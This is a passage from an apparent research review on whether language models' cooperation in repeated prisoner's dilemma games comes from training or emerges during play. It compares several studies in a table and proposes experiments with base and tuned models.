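This experiment shows that fine-tuning can cause large changes in cooperation, but not that OpenAI's training produced GPT-4o's original tendency. Researchers would need GPT-4o's base model to test that. The steering experiments have a similar limit, since a direction that can change a choice may not be what normally determines it. Each steering experiment also relies on one small model for its main result.

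### Is trained cooperation spontaneous?

| | Models | Rounds | Talk | Written reasoning | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *CoopShift* | 21 versions from seven open families | 200, with a 99% chance of another | No | Yes | 5 per setting |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and 72B | 50, described as "many" | No | Varied | 10 or 15 in the named game, 3 to 5 when disguised |
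| Bin Tareaf | 12 open models | 10 | No | Optional | 30 for most models |
| Chojnacki | Mainly Gemma-2B | The fourth round only | No | No | 64 histories per feature |

Wu and colleagues would not call cooperation spontaneous if training instilled the tendency, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could call it inherent. The disagreement is partly about words, because both groups could accept that a model learned to cooperate in training and that nobody asked it to cooperate in the game.

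Researchers can also check the claims in each description. Wu and colleagues write that developers fine-tune models to be cooperative. In *CoopShift*, tuned models often cooperated less than their base versions, although those models are much smaller than GPT-4. An "inherent" tendency to cooperate should persist through changes that leave the game the same, but in several models it did not persist when the labels or the order of options changed. Cooperation can also depend on the partner. The three larger models always cooperated with one another, but when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired them with Llama-3-8B, both players defected almost constantly.

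Researchers could distinguish a trained habit from cooperation discovered during play by having the base and tuned versions of one model play a repeated dilemma, with the choices labeled neutrally and listed in random order. Some partners would return cooperation and others would ignore it. A model with a trained habit would cooperate from the first round with both kinds of partner, and the earliest version to do so would show which stage of training produced the habit. A model that discovered cooperation during play would rarely cooperate at first, then do so more often only with partners that returned it.

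Testing the influence of human writing is harder, because researchers would have to change the pretraining text. They could train small models from scratch with and without discussions of game theory, or with different amounts of cooperative dialogue, and then have the models play the same games.
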